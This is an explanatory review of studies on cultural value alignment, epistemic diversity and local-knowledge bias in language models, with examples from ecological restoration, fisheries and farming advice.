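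Asking questions in a local language helps models reach local facts, as Zhang and colleagues found, but it is less reliable at bringing their answers closer to local values. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) put Pew questions from 12 Asian countries and territories to models including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English and in local languages. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but not on religion, and they were especially poor at matching the views of religious minorities. Using local languages narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models with survey respondents in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and warn that skill in a language does not guarantee a cultural fit.

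### Do the answers measure anything stable?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' survey answers are much less steady than people's when the format of a question changes. They gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The average answer often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. Reversing the options could therefore shift the average answer by more than a typical difference between countries.

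Answers to less direct questions also varied with the prompt. Khan and colleagues had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. When they asked the models to give two or three sentences of reasons before the rating, the results changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

Forcing a choice can also create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. This could mean that the bias was never there, but the neutral answer could equally be a learned response from training. A ministry that asks a model where to spend a limited budget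 is also asking for a choice without a neutral option.

In another test, the models answered as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. Their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A software-optimised prompt for the task reduced the ratio to 1.94. These ratios probably overstate the failure, because each country's answer is an average over many people, and averages differ less than individual answers do. A model that picks one option per question will be far from these averages, as many real Jordanians would be from the Jordanian average.

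Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test on 12 models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small open models. They compared the combined variation from rewording the instructions and from random sampling with the spread between models. The combined variation was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the original study. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings.

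Even so, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including four from China, fell in its self-expression half. Their noise ratio compares models with one another, so a high value makes it uncertain whether GPT-4o leans further than Mistral, but it isn't evidence against a lean that both share. Asking every question in English raises a more serious doubt, because the language itself could produce the lean.

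The other two models could not be placed because they did not answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused those about national pride. In the comparison of Chinese and American models, DeepSeek-R1 gave invalid answers 57% of the time on average. The questions models are most likely to refuse are often the ones on which cultures differ most, so leaving them out distorts the result.

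### How researchers have responded

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers commit publicly to their methods before running these tests, so that nobody can pick the wording that gives the most striking result. They do not regard the tests as "fundamentally invalid".

Models' responses appear to be more consistent when they are asked to estimate a population's answers. Daryani and colleagues cite research in which rewording the prompt barely changed such estimates, with correlations above 0.96. However, an estimate of Jordanians' answers shows what a model has learned about Jordanians, not which values shape its advice to someone who hasn't mentioned Jordan.

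Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) argue in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that survey-style questions often draw neutral or cautious replies. They rewrote survey questions as dilemmas and measured the probability the model gave each choice. This is closer to ordinary use, though the model still chooses from options that a researcher wrote.

Some critics would drop opinion surveys altogether. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing models with survey statistics is a misguided way to assess cultural alignment. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out that a model might represent a culture well in its writing even if a multiple-choice test doesn't show it.

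A close match to a country's survey answers can also be misleading. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that models failed to reproduce the correlations between people's answers to different questions. In real surveys, for example, a person's view of religion helps predict their view of authority. A model could get both national averages right and still simulate a population in which the two are unrelated. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a trade-off in six small open models between matching a country's answers and preserving differences among the simulated people.

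### From survey answers to policy advice

The lean towards self-expression has appeared in many models and under many English wordings, so it is reasonable to check whether models' advice has the same lean, which the survey results cannot show. For example, an answer to the coastal village might put each fisher's freedom to choose ahead of obligations to the community.

None of the ten map questions mentions fish, land or taxes. The one closest to policy offers four national goals: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Someone who thinks the village should control its own lagoon has no obvious answer to choose. The questionnaire fixes both the problem and the possible answers, so it cannot show that a model blames fishers for what hotels have done, or that it omits the rāhui. A survey on the policy topic itself is a better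 baseline, and researchers have used a German survey of environmental attitudes this way.

National averages also hide minority traditions. A model could match the average New Zealander perfectly and never mention Māori ways of managing a fishery.

A model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to values surveys correlate with what they do, but warn against assuming the same of language models. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a comparison of three ways of probing a model's values, all of which correlated only weakly with its behaviour in situations where values mattered. To learn what a model tells the village, researchers have to examine its advice directly, for instance by counting the distinct claims across many answers.

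## How wide is the range of claims that models make?

Suppose two hundred people asked a model the village's question, each in their own words. To see how much they could learn between them, someone would have to collect all the answers, list every separate claim and count how often each one came up. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, did this for 155 topics and 27 models, which produced 1.7 million answers containing about 70 million claims. They were measuring epistemic diversity, which is the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers and how evenly those claims occur.

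### From answers to a number

The researchers started with prompts written by people, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". They removed requests for fiction, outlines and reading lists, and picked 200 of the remaining 479 at random. Every model answered all 200 on every topic, once from memory and once with passages from the web.

Thirty of the topics were general, including plastic waste, renewable energy and universal basic income. The other 125 were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Soweto uprising in South Africa and the Partition of India.

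A language model, Llama 3.1, then split each answer into single claims, three sentences at a time. Wright and colleagues next grouped claims with the same meaning. A common measure of text similarity can give contradictory claims a high score, such as 0.94 out of 1 for "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and a sentence denying it. They therefore put two claims together only if each implied the other, according to a smaller model trained to judge this. "A rāhui closes part of the lagoon for a time" and "under a rāhui, part of the lagoon is temporarily off limits" would count as one claim, and "a rāhui is permanent" as another.

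Automated judges, which the team had compared with human ratings, gave the groups 4.17 out of 5 for how well their claims belonged together. About 14% of the similar claims left outside a group should have been in it, which makes every model look somewhat more diverse than it is.

To score the result, the team borrowed a formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species, called Hill–Shannon diversity:

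diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which grows as claims are spread over more groups and more evenly among them. Its exponential is the effective number of groups, which is how many equally common groups would give the same entropy.

1. If four claims each make up 25% of the total, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386, and the diversity is exp(1.386) = 4.
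2. If the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the large claim contributes 0.138 to the entropy and each small one 0.150. The total is 0.587 and the diversity is exp(0.587), or about 1.8.

Both cases have four claims, but in the second a reader mostly sees the same one. The score is an effective number, so a model that scores twice as high is effectively twice as diverse, which isn't true of entropy.

The village's hundred answers, with 60 on quotas, 35 on catch shares and 5 on a rāhui, score about 2.3 out of a possible 3. If the five rāhui answers were about quotas instead, the score would fall to 1.9. But a model that gave 60 answers on the rāhui and 5 on quotas would also score 2.3, because the formula measures only how varied the answers are, not whose knowledge they contain.

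One more correction was necessary, because a varied source takes longer to sample. A thousand claims may capture nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer on a topic, and only part of what a varied one does. Counting the same number from each would understate the difference between them. The team estimated how complete each sample was, its coverage, from the claims that turned up only once or twice:

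coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In this formula, n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. If a model makes 1,000 claims on a topic, with 100 groups of one claim and 50 groups of two, its coverage is about 90%. This means its next claim has roughly a 90% chance of repeating one already in the sample. With 400 groups of one and 100 groups of two, coverage falls to 60%. For each topic, the researchers randomly discarded claims from the samples with higher coverage until their coverage matched that of the least complete sample.

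### Newer models and web search

The diversity of models' claims rose over the three years between the oldest model, GPT-3.5, and the newest, GPT-5. It rose in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, at most model sizes, but not in Qwen. The largest single increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's answers were more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o's.

No model matched the diversity of web search, though. As a baseline, the team searched Google for each topic and took up to 40 of the top pages. These pages had an average diversity of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. A University of Copenhagen press statement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the same averages give a difference of about 16%.

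The real gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages had much lower coverage than the models' answers and the researchers could not fill in the missing pages. Adding more web pages would have produced new claims faster than adding more answers from GPT-5.

The gap's meaning for an individual reader is less clear. The comparison is between what many people would see in total by searching and what they would see by asking a model. Few people would read 40 pages about democracy, let alone 200 chatbot essays. Someone who opens only the first search result might get less variety than someone who reads one long answer from a model.

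The score also counts false claims, so a model that gives five different wrong dates for the Soweto uprising adds five distinct claims to its total. A high score could come from wide knowledge, frequent mistakes or both, and Wright and colleagues did not check which. They acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

The newest model dates from August 2025, and the four families do not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The upward trend may have continued since then, but these data don't cover later models.

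### Model size, retrieval and country

Large models gave less varied answers than small ones. Medium-sized models scored about 910 for variety when answering from memory. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, scored 219 more on average, and large models, with at least 27 billion, scored 186 less. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same standard claims.

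That is plausible, but small models also make more mistakes, and mistakes are varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that wrong answers made up most of the diversity that training removed on one set of programming problems. Mistakes could also account for part of the gap between small and large models here. GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with any simple rule about size, because it scored highest and is unlikely to be small, though OpenAI does not publish its number of parameters.

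Retrieval affected diversity more than model size did. When the models received passages from the top 20 search results, the diversity of their claims rose by about 657, or roughly 70%, from an average of 940. The benefit was greater for the general topics and for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from the other countries. It was also greater where the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics.

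The team ran its searches in Google's US region. A search for the Tigray War from Addis Ababa might return different pages, and so give a model different material. The study therefore shows that retrieval passes on the strengths and gaps of whatever it searches, but it does not show that the sources available on Ethiopian or Argentine topics are less varied.

Without retrieval, most countries had similar scores, but the topics for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil drew more varied claims than the rest. The researchers offer no explanation. It seems unlikely that models know Ethiopian history better than French history. They may instead guess more about it, with guesses that differ from one answer to the next, but this is speculation.

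To find out whose knowledge the claims reflected, Wright and colleagues compared them with Wikipedia for eight countries whose local-language Wikipedias are large and active. They used GPT-5 to match the models' claims to the English and local-language versions of each article. They left out answers that had used retrieval, since these might repeat a Wikipedia page. Claims that matched the English article were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local one for five of the eight countries, and they were not significantly less diverse for any country. Matched claims were also more diverse for topics from the United States than for topics from any other country.

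An answer about the Dreyfus affair may therefore tell a reader less of what French editors chose to record than of what English-language editors did. The study's design could exaggerate this difference, because the prompts were all in English and the team selected topics whose English article had reached a certain quality rating, without requiring the same of the local article. If a local article is short, it offers fewer claims to match, so the shortage of matches is partly due to Wikipedia.

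Even a perfect match with Portuguese Wikipedia would be little evidence that a model covers Kayapó or Yanomami knowledge, although "Indigenous peoples in Brazil" was one of the topics. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that a country is a rough proxy for a community, and that outsiders chose the topics for some countries.

### Why do other studies find so much sameness?

A year before the University of Copenhagen's statement, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported much bleaker results in a widely discussed study, *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, using requests based on what real users had typed into chatbots. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists in pairs. A similarity of 1 means that two answers have the same meaning, as far as the software can tell.

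When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity between different models' answers was nearly as high, at 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, both wrote "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

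Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but these usually answered unrelated requests, and Jiang and colleagues describe them as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer baseline, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of answers from the original study that address the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

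So a good part of the similarity comes from answering the same request in the same kind of prose. Some of the effect remains, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Nobody has a human baseline yet, and people might often choose time as a river too, since the metaphor is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models wrote most of the answers they received.

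They also counted ideas directly. Among 617 newer answers that used a single metaphor for time, 85.1% used the river. The Hill–Shannon diversity of these metaphors was 1.86, very close to the worked example with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

When Wright and colleagues applied Jiang's method to their own answers, most of the rise in variety over time disappeared. So did the effects of model size and retrieval, though search results were still more varied than the models' answers. They conclude that whole-answer similarity is too blunt to detect differences in knowledge, and the example of the two sentences about Claude Shannon supports this. But the result also limits what their own trend can show. Although newer models seem to include more varied details, their answers don't necessarily start from more varied ideas.

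Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured something closer to the starting idea. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, requests with many valid answers, such as "Write a short article about a well-known physicist". For each profession, they collected 100 answers per model to each of six such requests and checked the names against Wikipedia's lists.

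Together, the ten models named 70 physicists, about 6% of the 1,077 on the list. Across six professions, the share named ranged from 2% of composers to 24% of women philosophers. Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles about a physicist. In a separate test, models asked to prove that infinitely many prime numbers exist repeatedly gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

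Some of this narrowness comes from the wording of the request. It asked for someone "well-known", and most of the 4,983 composers on Wikipedia's list are not famous. A person asked the same thing might well say Mozart. The repetition is stronger evidence of narrowness than the percentages, because there is more than one very famous physicist.

Models could often give more names when asked. Ten separate answers to the same request contained an average of 2.9 different valid names. When a user kept asking for a different person in one conversation, ten turns produced 8.2. Raising the temperature changed the wording but had little effect on which person the model chose. There was a similar difference in the rāhui tests between knowledge a model lacked and knowledge it gave only when prompted, and here the models had much of the knowledge.

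These results are compatible with a rise in the diversity of claims. A hundred essays about Einstein can contain thousands of distinct facts about him. Wright and colleagues would find the essays varied because their prompts had already fixed the topic, while Kirsten and colleagues would record a single name because they studied the choice of topic. The village's question is more like a request to name a physicist. Nobody has mentioned quotas or a rāhui, so the model has to choose the topic, and varied detail about quotas would not help a reader who has never heard of a rāhui.

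### The same question in Bangla and English

Wright and colleagues prompted models only in English, so their study could not show how changing the language affects the answers. Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge* using CulturalNB, a set of 717 questions about Bengali culture, including 68 on traditional medicine and ecology. The questions came from local books, encyclopedias, Wikipedia, news and oral traditions, and bilingual annotators translated each one from Bangla into English by hand.

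Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question in both languages, once without help and once with a passage that contained the answer. The instructions always told the model to answer only from the cultural context of a Bengali community.

Two other language models, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral, judged the answers. Global substitution covers questions on local or contested matters where the judge decided that the model lacked the knowledge. It is the share of those cases in which the model gave a globally dominant account instead of expressing uncertainty. Institutional framing is the share of all answers that rested mainly on formal authorities such as governments, universities or published research. The table shows averages over the nine models.

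| Measure and judge | Bangla, no passage | Bangla, with passage | English, no passage | English, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global substitution, OpenAI judge | 32% | 32% | 66% | 75% |
| Global substitution, Mistral judge | 64% | 65% | 78% | 84% |
| Institutional framing, OpenAI judge | 14% | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| Institutional framing, Mistral judge | 39% | 36% | 57% | 40% |

Substitution was more common in English under both judges. Adding the local passage did not lower the rate, and in English the rate rose. However, the rate covers only answers that the judge thought showed missing knowledge. A passage containing the answer should leave fewer of these, and those that remain are the failures it did not fix. The percentage could therefore rise even if the number of substituted answers fell. The measure is also partly circular, because the judges' instructions list substitution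 as a sign of missing knowledge.

Another measure avoids the first problem because it covers all the local and contested questions. It counts how often a model gave a globally dominant answer in English but not in Bangla. Without the passage, the OpenAI judge found this shift in 43 to 50% of cases for most models, and in about a third for GPT-5.4. The Mistral judge's figures were mostly lower. Including the passage did not remove the shift and sometimes made it larger.

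The passage did help answers cover more of the viewpoints that experts had listed for each question. Bangla scores rose from between 0.50 and 0.64 to about 0.70 or more for many models. English scores also rose but usually stayed lower. The passage also closed most of the gap in institutional framing that the Mistral judge had found between the two languages. According to the OpenAI judge, English answers then had slightly less of this framing than Bangla answers. Some institutional framing is appropriate, since just over half of the questions rest on institutional knowledge.

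Hasan and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is only part of the problem, because a model can have access to the local account and still organise its answer around the global one. The shift between languages supports this conclusion better than the substitution rate does. The conclusion also fits the earlier example of a "temporary no-take zone", a description that keeps the facts about a closure but omits the rāhui.

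The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A native Bengali speaker judged the Bangla answers of two models, without the passages, and was stricter than either automated judge. The OpenAI judge put GPT-5.4's rate of global substitution at 21%, the Mistral judge put it at 52%, and the human put it at 75%. The lowest figure came from the judge made by the same company as GPT-5.4, but with only one human evaluator and two models, this could be a coincidence.

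On traditional medicine and ecology, the OpenAI judge flagged substitution in 4 to 22% of the relevant Bangla answers, depending on the model, and in 38 to 74% of the English ones. The Mistral judge flagged it in 52 to 76% of the Bangla answers and in even more of the English ones. This group has only 68 questions, and fewer count towards the rate, so each model's figures rest on few answers.

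## Whose expertise do models cite on restoring ecosystems?

Ecological restoration means helping damaged land or water recover, for example by planting trees, blocking the drains in a bog or keeping cattle off a hillside. It is one of the few subjects where researchers have counted which experts a chatbot names. In 2023, Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote 30 questions about restoration and asked ChatGPT 3.5 each one a thousand times between June and November. They published the results in 2024, and CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* summarises them for a general audience.

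### Thirty thousand answers

Ten of the questions were about knowledge, such as who the experts are and which projects matter. Ten were about the organisations involved, and ten were about the techniques.

The researchers counted every country name in the 10,000 answers about knowledge and sorted the names by region and income. They also picked 150 experts at random from the answers to the first question and searched the web by hand for each one's employer, country and gender. They used software to extract the names of organisations, kept the 265 that appeared at least ten times, and sorted them into types such as government agencies and Indigenous or community groups. To study techniques, they searched the answers for words that name ecosystems, kinds of plant and restoration methods, and used software to rate the statements about each method as positive, negative or neutral.

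| What the team counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| Countries | About two-thirds of mentions went to the United States, Europe, Canada or Australia, 6.1% to sub-Saharan Africa and 1.8% to South Asia |
| Experts | 66% worked in the United States, and 3.6% in low- or lower-middle-income countries |
| Organisations | 22.4% of mentions went to government agencies, and 2% to Indigenous and community groups |
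| Plants | Trees made up almost 92% of mentions |
| Ecosystems | Forests and wetlands took more than two-thirds of mentions, grasslands 14.6%, savannas 0.3% and drylands 0.3% |

The two-thirds figure measures which places ChatGPT 3.5's answers discuss, because the researchers counted names in those answers. Urzedo and colleagues describe the countries as the chatbot's sources, but it could not look anything up, and the count does not show which documents shaped its answers. CSIRO reports that more than two-thirds of the answers relied on male academics at American universities, but this combines two separate results, that 68% of the experts were men and that 66% worked in the United States.

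The list of experts also contained many errors. Of the 150 entries the team checked, 57 (38%) gave an inaccurate name or affiliation, or named someone with no connection to restoration.

All the table's results on plants and ecosystems come from ten prompts, and wording them differently might have changed the percentages a good deal. Repeating a prompt a thousand times measures very precisely how the model answers that prompt, but doesn't show how it would answer others.

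The 2% for Indigenous and community groups may be an undercount. Small groups are the most likely to appear only once or twice, so the rule of ten mentions may have removed some of them before the count began. But the team also found that the answers tended to describe grassroots work in general terms, as if all such groups were alike. A sentence about "engaging local communities" is rightly left out of a count of named organisations, because it does not tell the reader whom to ask.

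### Trees where no forest grew

Apart from any unfairness, the emphasis on trees could do ecological harm. A savanna is a grassland where fire and grazing animals keep the trees scattered, and the grasses and herbs between them need full sun. People can easily mistake it for a forest that has lost most of its trees. If they plant trees in the gaps, the shade kills those grasses and herbs, and animals that depend on open ground lose their habitat. Trees also usually draw more water from the soil than grass does, which can reduce the flow of nearby streams. Urzedo mentions soil degradation and water scarcity among the possible results.

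Planting trees may not help the climate. Grasslands and peatlands hold much of their carbon below ground, and a plantation can store less carbon, or emit more, than the land it replaced, according to *Estudo mostra que supervalorização das florestas pode ser obstáculo à restauração*, from the Brazilian conservation institute ISPN.

Mongabay's *To benefit biodiversity, climate, restoring lost forests works best* (2025) describes a study that used data on more than 14,000 vertebrate species to compare three ways of storing carbon: restoring lost forests, planting trees where none grew before, and growing crops for fuel. Restoring lost forests did best. Planting trees can therefore be good advice for a cleared rainforest but bad advice for a savanna, so an adviser has to find out what used to grow on the land before recommending anything.

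The researchers counted words, so the audit doesn't measure how often ChatGPT got this wrong. An answer that mostly discusses trees isn't a mistake if the question is about a forest. To measure the error, someone would have to ask about particular savannas and count how many answers recommend planting trees there. The ratings of tone are more worrying than the word counts. Only 2.3% of the content on techniques dealt with negative effects, and positive statements were about 25 times as common, so a reader who followed the advice would have had little warning that it could go wrong.

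This preference predates chatbots. Urzedo calls tree planting a "simplistic discourse" that has attracted most of the international money for restoration. A similar pattern appears in depictions of rewilding, which means letting land return to a wilder state. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Digital natures in the AI era* compares 4,667 images from the websites of nine British rewilding organisations with representations produced by chatbots. Both featured squirrels, beavers and fine scenery, and mostly left out scrub, carcasses and people.

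### Are restoration pledges a fair yardstick?

To judge whether ChatGPT gives a country too little attention, Urzedo and colleagues compared the country's share of ChatGPT's mentions with its share of the land area officially promised for restoration. They took the promises from the Paris Agreement, national schemes and international programmes such as AFR100, in which 34 African countries aim to restore more than 100 million hectares. A country with 5% of the promised area and 1% of the mentions would count as under-represented.

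ChatGPT never mentioned almost a quarter of the 81 countries with restoration pledges, and most of those it left out were poor. It neglected the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Central African Republic, which together plan to restore more than 16 million hectares by 2030. It did describe 40 high-income countries that had made no pledge.

This is a reasonable way to test whether the chatbot is useful where restoration is supposed to happen, but a poorer guide to where the expertise lies, because a government can promise to restore a million hectares before anyone in the country has done any restoration. The promised area may also not match the need. Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New scientific evidence on ineffective and unjust climate policies* (2025) quotes a researcher pointing out that many of the places where restoration could store the most carbon are in the Global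 North, although the burden has historically fallen on the South.

The pledges also conflict with the criticism of tree planting. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Navigating the Complexity of Forest Landscape Restoration* reports that many countries have promised to restore more land than they have available forest. It also describes a study of whether tree-planting projects in AFR100 countries target savannas. Nicola Stevens, one of the study's researchers, warns that the rush to plant trees is funding poorly assessed projects that could cause social and ecological harm. A chatbot that followed the pledges more closely might therefore name more African countries but give them worse advice.

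Other baselines, such as population, would change the assessment again. Polynesia accounted for 5.2% of what ChatGPT offered on East Asia and the Pacific. The team considers Polynesia poorly described, but 5.2% is a large share for a population so much smaller than China's or Indonesia's.

### What changed with GPT-4

Members of the same team then compared GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Between June and August 2023, they asked each model 20 questions about experts, sources and organisations, again a thousand times per question, and collected 40,000 answers.

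The researchers checked the first 100 unique experts in each model's answers and found that accuracy was 32.8% higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's answers also included 33 countries missing from GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, and left out only four that appeared there. GPT-4 listed about twice as many organisations, and the share of experts working in the United States fell from 73% to 57%.

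The balance between rich and poor countries hardly changed, however. The most-mentioned 8% of countries accounted for 72.2% of all mentions by GPT-3.5-turbo and 75.5% by GPT-4. Low-income countries got about 2%. The researchers' summary attributes 88% of GPT-4's evidence to high-income countries, but in their detailed results that figure also includes upper-middle-income countries, such as Brazil and China. The richest countries do dominate, but their share is lower than 88%.

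Indigenous groups made up about 10% of GPT-4's mentions of organisations, which the team reports as a slight increase of 2% over GPT-3.5-turbo. If this means percentage points, GPT-3.5-turbo's share was about 8%, four times what the first audit found for a model of the same generation. The two studies used different questions and may have sorted organisations differently. Either way, the first audit's 2% can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

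The team asked GPT-4 for the "main" experts and named no country. Like the requests for a well-known physicist, this wording invites the most famous names, and GPT-4 might have done much better if asked who restores mangroves in Tanzania. The team also acknowledges that nobody has counted how many restoration experts each region has, so 57% could be far too high or only somewhat too high.

OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, and no one appears to have repeated either audit on a current one. Newer chatbots can search the web, and Wright and colleagues found that claims were more varied with retrieval and in the newest model they tested. This gives some reason to expect longer and more accurate lists of experts, but less reason to expect a different balance, since GPT-4 also lengthened the list and left the proportions much the same.

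### Newer tests mostly measure accuracy

Researchers have tested later models on conservation, fire and farming, but usually to check whether their answers are correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested five models on 21,955 species from the main international list of threatened wildlife. The models gave the correct taxonomic classification 94.9% of the time, but the correct conservation status only 27.2% of the time.

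Retrieval can help a great deal. Imperial College London's *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions* describes an exam given to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exam was based on Conservation Evidence, a database that summarises studies of what works in conservation. The resulting paper, *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, reports that a well-designed system can find evidence as well as human experts. In *AI4Fire*, a study on wildfire, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave six models a tool for querying a database. Every model's accuracy on database questions rose from 16% or less to at least 88%, but none could forecast staffing better than a rule that repeats today's number.

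All of these tests use an official record or the published literature as the answer key. A model could score perfectly on Conservation Evidence and still have none of a village committee's knowledge, unless a scientist had studied the committee and published the results.

Models' farming advice can also be skewed in how it treats women. In *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo asked five models from 2024 about women farmers in India. All five broadly agreed that gender does not determine who farms well. Yet when asked for technology to lighten women's work, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mainly suggested hand weeders and basic seed planters, not power weeders or motorised sprayers. The models also often stated that women "can" obtain land, without adding that women own only about 11% of the farmland in India's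 rural landowning households. They rarely accounted for places such as Bihar, where men have left to find work and women now run some of the farms, often with machines.

The advice was, if anything, too traditional. Local knowledge includes what people in Bihar worked out last year, and a model that associates Indian women with hand tools can miss recent knowledge as easily as an old custom. The researchers looked only at first replies and gave no counts, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

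Language may add to the skew. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that the services in one initiative mostly reason in English and translate the result. It also calls for models that can handle the local names farmers use for crops and pests. Hasan and colleagues found that English pulls answers about Bengali culture towards globally dominant accounts. If it does the same to farming advice, a farmer who asks in Gikuyu could get such an account in translation, but nobody has tested this.

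### Indigenous and local ecological knowledge

Few studies directly test language models on traditional and Indigenous knowledge of ecosystems. People in many parts of the world have long managed land by burning it on purpose. *The Integration of Traditional and Indigenous Knowledge with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reviews the literature on fire and describes combining such knowledge with AI as an emerging area. A small set of Bengali questions on traditional medicine and ecology is among the closest things to a direct test.

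A related test, *BhashaBench V1* (2025), draws on Indian government and professional exams in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. Models did well on law but poorly on Ayurveda, and did better in English than in Hindi in all four fields. They would probably do even worse on customary land management, because most of it lacks the textbooks and professional exams that Ayurveda has.

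The other test, from *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu, 2026), covers Igbo culture in Nigeria and is based on Indigenous sources that native speakers checked. Most models already had severe gaps in knowledge in English, and the gaps did not get significantly worse in Igbo. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more knowledge when asked in Igbo. Zhang and colleagues found that using the local language usually helped, but they had left out the weakest models, and changing the language cannot bring out knowledge that a model never acquired.

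Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, doubt that more data alone would fill such gaps, because so little Indigenous knowledge exists in digital form. With Inuit partners, they listed nine areas of knowledge, from governance to food, and used the list to search 417 documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. They looked at where Inuit knowledge appears and whether the text presents communities as contributors to research or as people to whom things happen. They did not test any chatbot's answers this way, but applying the same distinction to a restoration answer would tell researchers more than counting organisations does. Communities also have a right to decide whether they want their knowledge in a model at all.

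Some ecological knowledge may not fit into text. *What AI Cannot Know* (2026) argues this with an example from a farm in Ontario, where an uncle taught a teenager to judge whether a field was ready for planting by pressing a handful of earth. The uncle explained, "You have to feel it." The argument is strong for the skill itself, but it applies to books as much as to chatbots. Farming guides do describe how to squeeze a handful of soil and see whether it crumbles, and a chatbot can pass that on. It can also tell a newcomer to take the handful to a neighbour who has worked the same field for years, and researchers could count how often models do this.

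## Which environmental policies do models propose?

A model can name the right experts and still propose a narrow range of remedies. Critics argue that chatbots mostly propose incremental remedies, which adjust the existing system, as when a ministry lowers the village's catch limit by a tenth. A transformative remedy changes who owns something, who decides about it or how much an economy produces, as when the state hands control of the lagoon to a village committee.

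### Nine problems, 1,512 answers

Much of the argument relies on *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* (2025), which Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia published in Environmental Research Letters. They tested four chatbots from 2023: ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude Instant and Claude 2 from Anthropic. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), the team wrote 14 prompts about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and solutions of an environmental problem, and used them for nine problems, from climate change and deforestation to marine plastic and the decline of fisheries. Three researchers separately put every prompt to every chatbot, which makes 1,512 answers (14 × 9 × 4 × 3).

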